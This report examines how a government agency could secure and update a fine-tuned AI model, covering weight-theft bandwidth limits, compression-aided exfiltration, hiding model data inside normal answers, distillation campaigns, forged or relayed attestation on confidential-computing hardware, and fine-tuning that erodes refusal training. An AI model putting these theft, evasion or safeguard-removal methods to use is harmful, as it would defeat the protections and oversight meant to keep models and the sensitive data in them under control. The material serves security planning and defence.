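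The security levels depend on what attackers can do, which changes over time. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make less well-funded attackers more dangerous. A system that meets SL3 today could therefore fall below it later, even if the system itself stays the same.

### What a classified facility already provides

A government agency starts with several advantages over an AI company. Thiergart and colleagues take many of their physical security requirements from US rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. These rooms have unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio emissions, and no wireless devices. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store the material. The *SL5 Control Catalog* uses the Pentagon's impact level 6 as its baseline for computer systems.

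Governments can also investigate their staff more thoroughly than companies can. Thiergart and colleagues describe their vetting scheme as the closest a private company can feasibly get to a government clearance, but leave open whether it is good enough.

But these rules mainly keep outsiders away from secrets, and a cleared engineer already has access. RAND notes that several US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security. The draft standard therefore puts the weights in a separate enclave within the isolated network. Only tested and signed code can run there, two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights, and nobody may be in the room alone. At the maintenance agency, the engineer who runs the retraining could start a job but couldn't export the result by himself.

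RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought a model couldn't be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. The maintenance agency could probably limit access to five engineers, since its mechanics need only the model's answers.

Compromised suppliers are harder to deal with, because a guarded room doesn't protect against a chip altered at the factory. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such a chip could bypass every other protection. They recommend X-ray inspection, electrical tests and lists of approved manufacturers. For encrypted traffic between buildings, they recommend two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. Governments can also get vetted chips for some components through the Trusted Foundry program. RAND's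 SL5 is stricter and requires an organization to make its own hardware or get it from an extremely reliable source. Few companies can make AI accelerators, so this requirement leaves an agency very little choice.

### How long 140 gigabytes takes to leave

A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 gigabytes. An intruder could copy it out in about 3 hours over an ordinary office connection of 100 megabits per second. At 1 megabyte per second, the transfer would take about 39 hours, so an intruder who started on Friday evening could finish by Sunday morning.

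A limit on how much data can leave a data center makes stealing a model over the network much slower. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave the data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, however clever the attack. The limit has to be enforced in hardware, because an intruder who controls the servers could switch off a software limit.

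The agency can set a very tight limit on outgoing data. If mechanics and planners ask 1,000 questions a day and each answer has 500 words, the answers come to about 3 megabytes. A limit of 10 megabytes a day would be more than enough, and copying out the full model at that rate would take 38 years.

Compression weakens the limit considerably. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that ordinary compression has to leave a model ready to run quickly, whereas a thief can take time to repair a damaged copy. Their method sorts small groups of weights into clusters, stores only each group's cluster number, and then does the same with the remaining errors. After the theft, the thief rebuilds approximate weights and trains the model a little more to restore its abilities.

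Brown and colleagues compressed a model of 1.5 billion weights 16-fold, and its accuracy on a standard test of knowledge fell by only 1.6%. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. A model of 7 billion weights, compressed to about 1.5 bits per weight and given much less repair, did less well. It answered 48.5% of the questions correctly, on a test where guessing gives 25%. The measured errors suggest that a 70-billion-weight model might tolerate 160-fold compression, but they didn't test this by rebuilding one.

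The maintenance model has another weakness. If the agency fine-tuned it with a low-rank adapter, the secret part is a small add-on to a public model. An adapter with 200 million weights takes up only 0.4 gigabytes:

| What the thief takes | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 megabyte per second | At 10 megabytes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 140 GB | 3 hours | 39 hours | 38 years |
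| Model compressed 16 times | 8.75 GB | 12 minutes | 2.4 hours | 2.4 years |
| Model compressed 100 times | 1.4 GB | 2 minutes | 23 minutes | 140 days |
| Adapter only | 0.4 GB | 32 seconds | 7 minutes | 40 days |

Thiergart and colleagues recognize that a limit on outbound data works only if the model is much larger than the output its users need. An adapter barely meets this condition. The original reports don't meet it, since 200,000 of them at 500 tokens each come to roughly 0.4 gigabytes of text. An intruder who reaches the training machines may take the reports instead of the weights.

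A slow theft gives defenders more time to notice. If the chance of detection is p per day and the theft takes T days, Brown and colleagues put the thief's chance of success at (1 − p)ᵀ. With p = 1%, a theft that takes 39 hours succeeds 98% of the time and one that takes 140 days succeeds 24% of the time. Because p is hard to know, these percentages are more useful for comparing limits than for predicting thefts.

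If the agency inspects all outgoing traffic, the thief may have to hide pieces of the model inside normal answers. Brown and colleagues calculate the time in days as

T = M / (c × E × N × s)

M is the model's size, c is the factor by which compression shrinks it, E is the daily output per user, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. With 50 accounts, 30 kilobytes of text per account per day and a tenth of it hidden, the model would take more than 25 years to steal even if compressed to a hundredth of its size. Public services have far more accounts and may also send images or video, which can hide much more data.

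*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes an even tighter arrangement for the most capable models. A weaker model outside the enclave writes the full answer and sends the stronger one short questions, so only a few bits have to cross the boundary. But while some of RAND's experts called output limits incredibly useful, others thought they would fail and severely hamper legitimate users. That objection is more convincing for a public chatbot with millions of users than for an agency with a thousand questions a day.

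A limit on network transfers doesn't stop someone from copying the model onto a portable disk, and 140 gigabytes fits on a cheap one. The agency also has legitimate reasons to move its model, such as sending a new version to another base. The draft standard requires encrypted disks for any transfer above the limit, so security depends as much on the people who handle those disks and their keys as on the network.

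Brown and colleagues found that a hidden watermark in the weights was the most promising defense they tested, because it requires few resources and is fairly robust. The watermark lets an owner prove that a copy is stolen, and a company could use that proof in court. But an enemy intelligence service would keep its copy hidden, so the owner could not test it for the watermark.

### Imitating a model through its answers

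The largest distillation campaigns on public record targeted commercial models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The campaigns concentrated on skills such as coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

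According to Anthropic, the developers bought access through resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced any accounts the company banned. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Individual requests looked harmless, and the pattern was visible only across tens of thousands of similar requests from accounts with shared payment methods and matching timing. Anthropic says it identified the developers from network addresses and other technical data, in some cases with help from other companies.

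Anthropic competes with the three companies and supports the chip export controls that it says such campaigns undermine. It published totals and a description of its methods, but not the underlying logs. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusation in a long dispute over the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Anthropic itself says distillation is generally legitimate, since developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

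Collecting the answers costs little compared with developing a leading model. If the average answer had 1,000 tokens and the price was $15 per million tokens, 16 million answers would cost about $240,000. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4. The imitator still has to pay for its own base model and training, and Brown and colleagues note that models distilled this way usually perform significantly worse than the original.

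Queries can also recover some of a model's weights. Brown and colleagues cite earlier research that extracted the exact final layer of a language model through ordinary access. This is theft, but the final layer is a small part of a large model and can't be used to answer questions without the rest.

A campaign on this scale would be impractical against the maintenance agency, whose system handles 1,000 questions a day. Matching MiniMax's total would take all of that traffic for more than 35 years. The agency can also tie each account to a named person and limit the number of questions. A spy with an account would gain more from a few well-chosen questions about informants, which limits on volume wouldn't stop.

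### Encrypted memory and attestation

Encryption on disk protects weights only until a computer has to use them. Confidential computing, which RAND includes in SL4, keeps them encrypted in memory while the model runs, so administrators cannot read them. It also provides attestation, a signed statement of what software the processor has loaded, so a remote customer can check the machine before trusting it.

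Suppose the maintenance agency stores its encrypted weights with the cloud company and keeps the key. When a server starts, its main processor and its AI accelerator each measure their own software and sign the results. The agency checks that the signatures come from the manufacturers' chips, that the accelerator is in its protected mode, and that the measurements match the expected values. It sends the key only if all three checks pass. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia's recent accelerators protect weights, questions and answers in memory and on the links between chips.

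*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that Nvidia's H100 accelerator does not encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other accelerators. The newer Blackwell chips encrypt both, but Thiergart and colleagues object that the chips still rely on the main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code. A flaw in the processor can therefore expose a model on the accelerator.

Researchers have found such flaws repeatedly. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) put a device between a server's processor and its memory to observe the encrypted traffic. They built it for under $1,000, although earlier work had estimated that such equipment would cost about $170,000. When the processors they attacked write the same data to the same memory location, the encrypted result is always identical, so an observer can learn to recognize values without decrypting them. The researchers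 used this to recover an Intel processor's attestation key, which let them forge the processor's signed statements. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running a model with no protection.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used a small circuit board that makes some writes to memory disappear. The processor then reads old data that still decrypts correctly, because the encryption doesn't show whether data is current. They could also use this method to forge attestation on Intel machines.

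These attacks require someone to open the server, but *Mior* (2026) describes one that uses only software. It defeats the protection on AMD processors and lets a malicious operator read a customer's memory or forge attestation, which confidential computing is supposed to prevent.

An attestation can also be genuine but come from the wrong machine. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can relay a trustworthy server's attestation while the customer's data goes to a compromised server. None of the seven methods they tested for tying the attestation to the connection prevented this.

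Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its technology is still not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, replies that physical access is exactly what such technology should protect against. Each position makes sense for a different kind of customer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that designers of server chips gave up resistance to physical attacks in exchange for speed, so customers have to trust the cloud company to guard its machines. An agency whose servers are in an accredited building already has guards and cleared technicians, so it can use encrypted memory mainly against remote intruders and administrators. Encrypted memory is much less useful to a customer who knows nothing about the building.

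### When the enemy has the machine

Commercial encrypted memory is weakest on a captured drone, where the army needs it most, because nobody is guarding the hardware. Anti-tamper hardware is designed for this situation, with sensors that detect when someone has opened or altered the device and a circuit that then erases the encryption keys. Thiergart and colleagues want such protection around an accelerator's computing cores and memory as well as its key storage, because the weights must be unencrypted during computation. They propose it for data centers, but the reasoning applies even more strongly to a drone.

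The difficult part is deciding where to keep the key. A drone that can restart its model by itself after losing power must store the key on board, where a skilled laboratory might extract it. If the crew instead loads the key before takeoff and the drone holds it only in memory that needs power, a crash that cuts the power erases the key. But a brief power failure in flight also erases it, and the drone then can't restart its model. Little is public about how well military anti-tamper hardware resists a well-equipped laboratory.

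Putting less on the device is safer. The tablet that mechanics carry to a broken vehicle could hold a small model trained only on equipment manuals, while the model trained on patrol reports stays in the data center. Losing the tablet would then not expose information about informants from those reports.

### What an accreditor can verify

An accreditor can test some of these protections directly, but has to take others largely on trust:

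| Protection | Possible test | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound limit | Try to send a 140 GB dummy file from inside the enclave | That no other route out exists |
| Two-person approval | Have one engineer try to export the weights alone | That two engineers won't conspire |
| Limits on questions | Exceed them from a test account | That nobody controls many accounts |
| Encrypted memory and attestation | Compare the signed measurements with approved values and the chip with a list of known machines | The chip's design, its maker and the guards |
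| Anti-tamper hardware | Open sample devices and check that they erase their keys | That the enemy has no better method |
| Honest suppliers | Inspect samples and purchasing records | Most of what happened in the factory |

The list of known machines partly protects against forged and relayed statements. Chuang and colleagues recommend releasing secrets only to particular processors in places known to be secure, and Intel says owners can use platform certificates to show which machines they control. An accreditor can walk through the building and match the certificates to the servers.

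The dummy file test is probably the most useful of these for the effort it takes. RAND's SL4 calls for both automated and manual attempts to steal the weights, and a team of testers could spend a week trying every route they can think of, including backups, maintenance connections and disks carried out by hand. They should also try a 0.4-gigabyte file, the size of the adapter, since a system that stops the full model might let the adapter through.

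## When does a changed model need a new approval?

The maintenance agency changes its model every month, so its authorizing official needs a rule for which changes require a new approval from her. Repeating the whole Risk Management Framework process for each change would take more than a month, but if she allowed every change without review, the original tests would soon be nearly worthless.

Under DoD's AI guide, adding a model to an already authorized system typically doesn't require a new authorization, as long as the cybersecurity team has put the model through Assess Only and found no unacceptable risk. The authorizing official has the final say. If the change alters the system's risk posture (roughly, how exposed it is and how well protected), the guide says the system "should need a new authorization", but it doesn't specify how large the alteration has to be.

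Cloud companies follow separate rules. According to FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026), they used to need the government's permission to make significant changes to a service with federal customers, which gave them a reason to build separate government versions. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), they now mostly just have to notify customers. Companies could adopt the new rules from July 4, 2026, and existing services must follow them from January 1, 2027, with a grace period.

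| Change | What can break | What US rules ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Patched library | Answers shift slightly, or the model won't load | DoD wants the model retested after repairs to serious flaws; cloud companies needn't announce routine patches |
| New prompt or retrieval source | The model drops an old instruction or shows documents to the wrong people | General change control, and an agreement for any connection to an outside system |
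| Retraining on fresh data | The model loses old skills, memorizes new secrets or refuses less reliably | Conditions for retraining set before use, with test results and a record of changes |
| New base model | Potentially anything the team tested before | A new Assess Only, and a new authorization if the risk posture changes |
| New use | Errors that were harmless become dangerous | A review of whether the old evidence meets the new requirements |
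| New network | Different users, data and routes for theft | An authorization for the receiving system that includes the model's evidence |
| Supplier's update to a hosted model | Behavior changes although the agency did nothing | Notice from the cloud company, sometimes only afterwards |

The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. Retraining may alter 200 million weights and leave the advice on pumps almost the same. Letting the model order parts by itself alters no weights, so its hash still matches the approved one, but a wrong part number that a mechanic would have caught now leads to the wrong part being delivered. Small edits to the prompt, the standing instructions that precede every question, can also do harm. If an engineer adds "always give a part number" to prevent vague answers, the model may start guessing where it used to send mechanics to the manual.

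### Why "significant change" stays vague

FedRAMP uses NIST's definition of a significant change, which is one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". Reasonable people could disagree about whether a particular update meets that definition.

The vagueness is partly deliberate. FedRAMP's draft advice from May 2025, *RFC-0009 Significant Change Notification Technical Assistance*, gives examples of each kind of change but forbids using them as a checklist, because a change that transforms one service may be minor in another. The draft leaves the classification to the cloud company alone. This is partly sensible, since the company knows its own service best, but the company also has a commercial reason to pick the category with the least paperwork. The 2026 rules provide some check by requiring companies to record how they classified each change and to show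 FedRAMP those records on request.

Comparing a model's old and new weights doesn't show how its behavior has changed, so the only way to find out whether a retraining is significant is to run the tests that a significant change is supposed to trigger. A workable rule for models therefore has to require those tests after every retraining, and only then decide whether the model needs a new approval.

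### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar method. Since a 2022 change in the law, it can approve a medical device together with a plan for changing it later. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies the method to devices that use AI.

The plan has three parts. The first describes a limited number of specific changes, such as retraining on new data from the same kind of patient. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, with test data kept separate from training data and pass marks fixed beforehand. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes combined. A manufacturer that follows the plan can release new versions without a new submission. According to FDA, a change outside the plan could require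 a new submission, and a change to the plan itself generally does. FDA also says that no plan can take a device beyond its intended use.

Fibresolve, a device that helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs from CT scans, has used such a plan. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the manufacturer, compared its second version with the approved one on the same 300 patients. The plan required the new version to meet the same overall targets as the original and to be at most 10 percentage points worse than it. The new version identified 44.6% of the patients who had the disease, up from 41.0%, and correctly cleared 88.0% of the rest, up from 86.6%. The first gain was three patients and could easily be chance, but the plan didn't require an improvement.

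An authorizing official could sign a similar plan along with the ATO. For the maintenance agency, the plan might allow monthly fine-tuning from the same base model, on the same kinds of report, at the same classification level and for the same users, if each new model passes an agreed set of tests. Switching to a new base model or letting the model order parts would fall outside the plan and need her approval. DoD already asks for part of such a plan, since it considers it key that teams define the conditions for retraining before a system goes into use.

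The comparison has limits. Fibresolve answers a yes-or-no question, and surgeons had taken tissue from 94.7% of the patients, so the right answers were unusually certain. Nobody is trying to defeat Fibresolve, whereas a security official has to expect attackers who study the tests. There is also still little experience with these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found one in only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024.

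### July's model at the gate

On July 1 the agency's training system finishes a new model. Before mechanics can use it, it has to pass a release gate.

The team starts with a fixed set of questions whose right answers it knows and which it has kept out of training. The number of questions matters more than people tend to expect. To notice a fall in accuracy from p₁ to p₂, using separate random samples for the old and new versions, the team needs about

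n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions for each version. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting apparent rises as well as falls, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. For a fall from 95% to 93%, n is about 2,200. That fall would mean 20 more wrong answers a day at 1,000 questions a day. A gate with only 500 questions would notice it about a quarter of the time.

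Testing both versions on the same questions can reduce the number needed, because only questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If 3% of the answers change from right to wrong and 1% change from wrong to right, about 780 questions are enough. If the figures are 6% and 4%, the net fall in accuracy is the same, but the team needs about 1,960 questions.

Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely. Even if every model is as good as the last, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one of twelve monthly tests will wrongly show a drop in performance. The team should decide in advance how to respond to an apparent drop, or it will get into the habit of rerunning the test until the model passes.

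Average accuracy can rise while some individual answers get worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied five updates within families of small open-weight models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points, but on one set of programming tasks, each new version failed between 17 and 40 of the 121 to 296 problems that the old version had solved. Sheng and Lu tried to predict which answers the new version would get wrong, for example from how confident it was, and found no signal that worked across tasks and updates. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points.

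So somebody has to read the broken answers. If July's model breaks 3% of 2,200 answers, an experienced mechanic could read all 66 in a day and see whether the errors are scattered, which may be acceptable, or all about brakes, which would not be.

A model can also change what it does with a question without changing its accuracy score. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of this:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

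Here g is the type of response a version gives to request x, such as answering, declining or passing the question to a person. If June's model sent 4% of questions to an expert and July's model answers all of them itself, D is at least 4%. D doesn't count a case where the two versions answer with different part numbers, because both responses are still answers. *RADE* recommends testing each update on fresh questions as well as the fixed set. Fresh questions make it harder for a team to tune its models, even unintentionally, to the questions it sees every month.

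### Harmless data, weaker safeguards

The gate has to repeat the security tests too, even if nobody has tampered with the reports, because ordinary fine-tuning can undo part of a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples severely degraded a model's safety. Screening the training data for harmful text doesn't prevent this, because the examples contain none.

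The choice of training examples affects safety. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that selected harmless examples the model represented similarly to harmful ones, and found that training on them degraded safety. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning also degraded safety in audio models, to an extent that depended on the audio encoder's design. It also cites a team that removed a model's safety training with a low-rank adapter for under $200. The agency also fine-tunes with low-rank adapters, though for a different purpose.

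This research largely concerns refusals of harmful requests, and mechanics seldom make such requests. The agency is more interested in whether the model still withholds informants' names and still ignores commands hidden in a report. These behaviors may be more or less durable than ordinary refusals, but they also come from training, so it would be rash to assume that they survive each new round. A monthly test could include 300 attempts to break each behavior. If none succeeds, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 1% for the success rate of similar attempts.

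### Staged release and rollback

If July's model passes, the agency gives it first to one depot, where staff ask about 50 questions a day, while the other depots keep using June's. After ten days, experts have 500 real answers to check. If none is dangerous, the rate of dangerous answers at that depot is probably below 0.6%, and the other depots can switch.

The old model should stay ready so that an operator can return to it within minutes. DoD notes that teams can do this with containers, which package a program with the software it needs. The guide's controls for the development phase include both keeping previous configurations and removing previous versions of software. A rollback requires the old version, but that version may have a flaw that the new one fixes, so keeping only the most recent approved predecessor would be a reasonable compromise. A rollback can't undo what the bad model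 has already done, such as revealing a name to a planner.

### What gets past the gate

Testing will miss a backdoor unless a test happens to contain its trigger. It can also miss ordinary errors. If one question in 1,000 is about a certain pump, a representative set of 2,200 questions will have about two on it, and a model that always gets that pump wrong will lose only a tenth of a percentage point. The team can add questions about rare equipment where mistakes are dangerous, but only for equipment it thinks to include.

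Slow decline is harder to spot than a sudden fall. Reliably detecting a loss of half a point a month would take about 31,000 questions per version if each version were tested on a separate sample, but in a year that loss would lower accuracy from 95% to 89%. The remedy is to compare each model with the one the official originally approved as well as with last month's. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also used the authorized version as their benchmark.

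The fixed questions can go out of date. If the army changes the recommended seal for a pump in November, a model that has learned about the change from recent reports will fail the old question, and one that hasn't will pass. The gate then favors the worse model until someone corrects the answer key.

### Updates the agency didn't choose

A model on a supplier's servers can change without any action by the customer, unlike the maintenance agency's downloaded base model. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of three bugs that degraded Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of requests. The interface used by customers' software stayed the same, so customers could not have detected the problem from it.

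Chishti and colleagues propose that customers test model updates themselves. The customer writes down how the model must behave, tests each category of risk separately and blocks any update that fails. In their example, more than 95% of database programs must pass their tests, every structured output must have a valid format and no program may violate a security rule. They tried this on Claude models with 25 prompts. One database function passed all its tests on one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, under the same model name. They suspect an unannounced update, but identical prompts also gave varying results within their trial, so the difference may have been chance. They concede that they set their thresholds by intuition and don't know how many times to repeat a test for a reliable result.

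A customer's gate also can't block an update that the supplier has already made for everyone. Customers use version pinning to avoid such updates, by having their software request a fixed, usually dated, version of the model. Pinning works only if the supplier leaves that version unchanged. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports the same experiment on the August 6, 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, run eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June. An effect present in every May run was exactly zero in every June run, and the paper concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation. This is a single case, and an unnoticed fault in the experiment might also produce eight exact zeros. Customers would have trouble telling such a fault from a silent update because they can't inspect the supplier's servers.

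FedRAMP's rules only partly fill this gap. A company that trains on federal customers' data, or sends it to a new outside AI service, must give notice 30 business days before it starts and again 10 business days before. A company that puts a new model in an already approved AI service can give notice up to 10 business days after the change, if the data doesn't reach any new service. Normal fixes and improvements to existing software count as routine and need no notice, and a company could plausibly classify a small update to an existing model as routine.

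An agency that wants more has to get it in the contract. It could ask the supplier to name the exact version, announce changes beforehand and keep the old version running for, say, six months. DoD's list of controls already includes notification agreements with suppliers. *Recursive Governance* (2026) would go further for AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. It proposes that the customer suspend an agent as soon as the supplier releases a new version of its model, and reinstate it only after new tests. That may be right for a system that orders parts, but mechanics with a broken vehicle would lose the model's help every time the supplier issued an update. They could keep using a properly pinned version during the tests. But pinning shouldn't last forever, because it also preserves the model's flaws.

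### Delivery across an air gap

An air gap prevents silent updates because the supplier can't reach the model, but it also delays the updates that users want. That delay can be serious. In *Acquiring Maintainable AI-Enabled Systems*, Cruickshank and Kohtz (2023) explain that a model that recognizes vehicles in the countryside may fail in a city, so a unit on the move might need to retrain it several times in one operation. A hosted model doesn't work without a connection, and sending contractors to retrain it that often could cost too much. Cruickshank and Kohtz, both Army officers, recommend that contractors supply the expertise while service members monitor and retrain the models. That only works if the government has bought the rights to the technical data, which program offices often fail to understand.

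For an isolated base, the maintenance agency could train and test each model centrally and send a courier with a disk. If the base model is already installed there, the disk needs to hold only the 0.4-gigabyte adapter, the test results and the signatures. Staff at the base would check the signatures and run a shorter test on their own machines, because different chips or rounded weights can change the model's answers.

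If the courier takes three weeks, July's model arrives about when August's is finished. The base might sensibly take only every third model and spend more time checking each one. It needs to store the previous version on site so that a rollback doesn't have to wait for the courier. Reports of wrong answers also go by courier, so the agency may send out at least one more model before it learns that the last one was bad.

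### Models that learn while in use

A gate needs a finished version to test, and a model that adjusts its weights after every repair will have changed before the team gets through 2,200 questions. DoD lists continued training after deployment among the threats to AI systems, alongside theft and evasion, but doesn't forbid it. The guide treats when learning stops as a question of operational risk and recommends change control and monitoring whatever the answer. FDA doesn't forbid it either, but a manufacturer's plan has to state whether software or people will implement each change, and whether it will reach all devices or only some. Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of the version in force until August 2025, explicitly includes models that update themselves.

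*Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a textbook chapter on AI systems that handle personal data, warns that learning in small steps can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. A maintenance model updated all winter on reports about frozen fuel lines could get worse at handling reports about overheating. The chapter describes a common compromise, which is to retrain the model fully every month or year, make small updates in between when something is urgent, and keep older versions in case an automatic update goes wrong.

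For most government uses, the simplest arrangement is to train a copy of the model on new reports while a fixed version answers questions. At set times, the team saves the copy and sends it through the gate. The agency's monthly schedule already works this way. The delay would be too long for some systems, such as one that has to recognize an enemy's radio signals as they change from hour to hour. An official who approves such a system is approving the limits within which it may change itself, and she should insist on a fixed older version that takes over when the system exceeds those limits.

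## Do long approvals make government systems safer?

July's version of the maintenance model can pass a release gate within a few weeks, but the first authorization of the whole system may take more than a year. Reformers think most of that time goes into paperwork. Defenders of the process reply that a system holding many Secret reports should not be used until someone has examined it properly. There is some evidence about where the time goes, but almost none about whether the long process makes systems safer.

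### How long approvals take

For its August 2026 study *Outpaced*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched public and internal government records for data on approval times. It found no baseline for the whole process or for any single step. People also disagree about when the process starts. Program managers count from the contract award, officials from the arrival of a complete package, and contractors from the day they learn the requirements, so a program manager could truthfully report two years and an official three months for the same system.

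CSET therefore relied on documents, testimony, news reports and practitioners' experience. It describes its method as qualitative and says it can't precisely measure the effect of any one reform. Its main figures on duration come from an unnamed cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, in which the longest timeline was 36 months. More than half the projects lost time waiting for credentials or access to document portals. Teams whose projects took over a year partly blamed unclear or inaccessible expectations. The 20 projects may not be typical.

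*Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process* (Porchia and Finkenstadt, 2025) draws on 17 interviews that Naval Postgraduate School students conducted with Air Force and Navy personnel. It gives an expected timeline of 6 to 18 months, with some cases reaching 24. One series of 17 tasks in the compliance database can take from weeks to more than six months, depending largely on the quality of the paperwork. Interviewees said there was little formal training, and most people discovered their mistakes only at final approval.

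The 17 interviews help identify causes of delay but are too few to show how common each cause is. The study also reports that an Air Force "fast track" has cut approvals to as little as five weeks, but its source is a 2018 post from the civilian General Services Administration, and the Air Force didn't start its fast track until 2019.

### Waiting in line and being examined

According to CSET, first-time applicants lose much of their time before the formal process begins or in its early steps. It follows an invented program manager who wants to field a commercial drone swarm. The obstacles she meets come from practitioners' accounts:

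| Stage | What causes delay | Is anyone examining the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an authorizing official | No directory of officials, and backlogs that can exceed a year | No |
| Learning the official's requirements | Portals with separate credentials, and restrictions even on blank forms | No |
| Choosing the level of protection | Disagreement over what counts as a national security system | Only its purpose and data |
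| Assessment | Assessors who don't know the technology | Yes |
| The official's decision | Hundreds of systems per official, and packages returned for missing documents | Mostly on paper |

Time spent in the first two stages does not make the system more secure. In the drone example, the assessor is given one or two weeks for the review but takes about a month. If the whole approval took 18 months, the review would take up about 6% of that time.

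The assessment may not be thorough either. CSET reports that assessments range from a phone call to a document review to a physical inspection. Some assessors ask cloud projects for paperwork about physical hardware irrelevant to their design. These assessors are unlikely to ask how the maintenance agency protects its training samples.

But officials have a reason to withhold approval. In the drone example, the official wants every applicable control in place before she signs because she fears the team will stop improving security afterward. At the maintenance agency, the team replaced the labeling software because the official could refuse to sign. That is a good argument for letting her refuse, but it doesn't justify making the agency wait a year before anyone tries the shared password.

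Incentives make the queue worse. The official's independence from the schedule protects security, but it also means that when the official asks for one more document, the program manager bears the full consequences of the delay.

### What auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has documented several causes of delay. In a 2021 review that CSET cites, three of five weapons programs had awarded contracts without stating what the cybersecurity process would require. The contracts used phrases such as "comply with the RMF", which contractors said didn't tell them what the government wanted. In 2024 agencies told GAO that cloud providers often submitted incomplete documentation. Some agencies wanted new cloud services but wouldn't sponsor their authorization because of the cost.

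Even the buyers can find the rules confusing. Porchia and Finkenstadt describe a 2019 dispute over a Marine Corps web service, in which a losing bidder complained that the winner lacked the right accreditation. GAO rejected the complaint because the Marine Corps hadn't said the accreditation had to come from the Marines or the Pentagon.

There is less evidence about systems that already have approval. Audits by GAO and agencies' inspectors general have found compliance failures and staff shortages in individual programs, according to CSET. It adds that programs rarely achieve continuous monitoring, a formal requirement since 2014, and that officials tend to revisit a system only when its ATO expires. Many approved systems therefore probably differ from what assessors saw. But these failures don't show that systems were breached, and neither study reports an audit that compares the security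 of quickly and slowly approved systems.

### Why one approval rarely counts twice

Reciprocity should shorten approvals by letting one official reuse another's assessment. GAO found in 2023 that the Pentagon had only partly carried out a recommendation to set up a reciprocity process, as Porchia and Finkenstadt note.

Suppose an Air Force official approves the maintenance model and an Army depot wants it too. The Army official may use different forms, care about different controls and want her own assessor to review the code. She may not know that the Air Force's approval package exists, because officials can't search one another's databases. If she does find it, the Air Force official has to grant her access, and she has to work out which parts apply to her depot. She also has little to gain from reusing the package, because she could be blamed for trusting a stranger's judgment if the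 model leaks reports, and nobody will punish her for repeating the review.

A 2024 Pentagon playbook lets officials take disputes over reciprocity to the department's chief information officer. CSET finds that programs often give up and build a new package instead, copying over the old documents by hand.

If the agency put raw intelligence from protected sources into its model, it would need a second ATO under the authority of the Director of National Intelligence's chief information officer. CSET expects this to happen more often as AI systems combine intelligence with operational data.

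Some refusals are justified, because an ATO covers how particular people use a system for a particular mission. If everyone at the Air Force base is allowed to read every patrol report but the Army depot employs contractors who are not, the same model is riskier at the depot. Nobody has measured how much of the repeated work is due to differences like this.

Sharing a platform works better. Porchia and Finkenstadt report that applications on a shared development platform at US Transportation Command inherit about 80% of their controls. The applications run on the same machines under the same rules, so the official has less reason to doubt that the earlier assessment applies.

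### ChatGPT's wait for GenAI.mil

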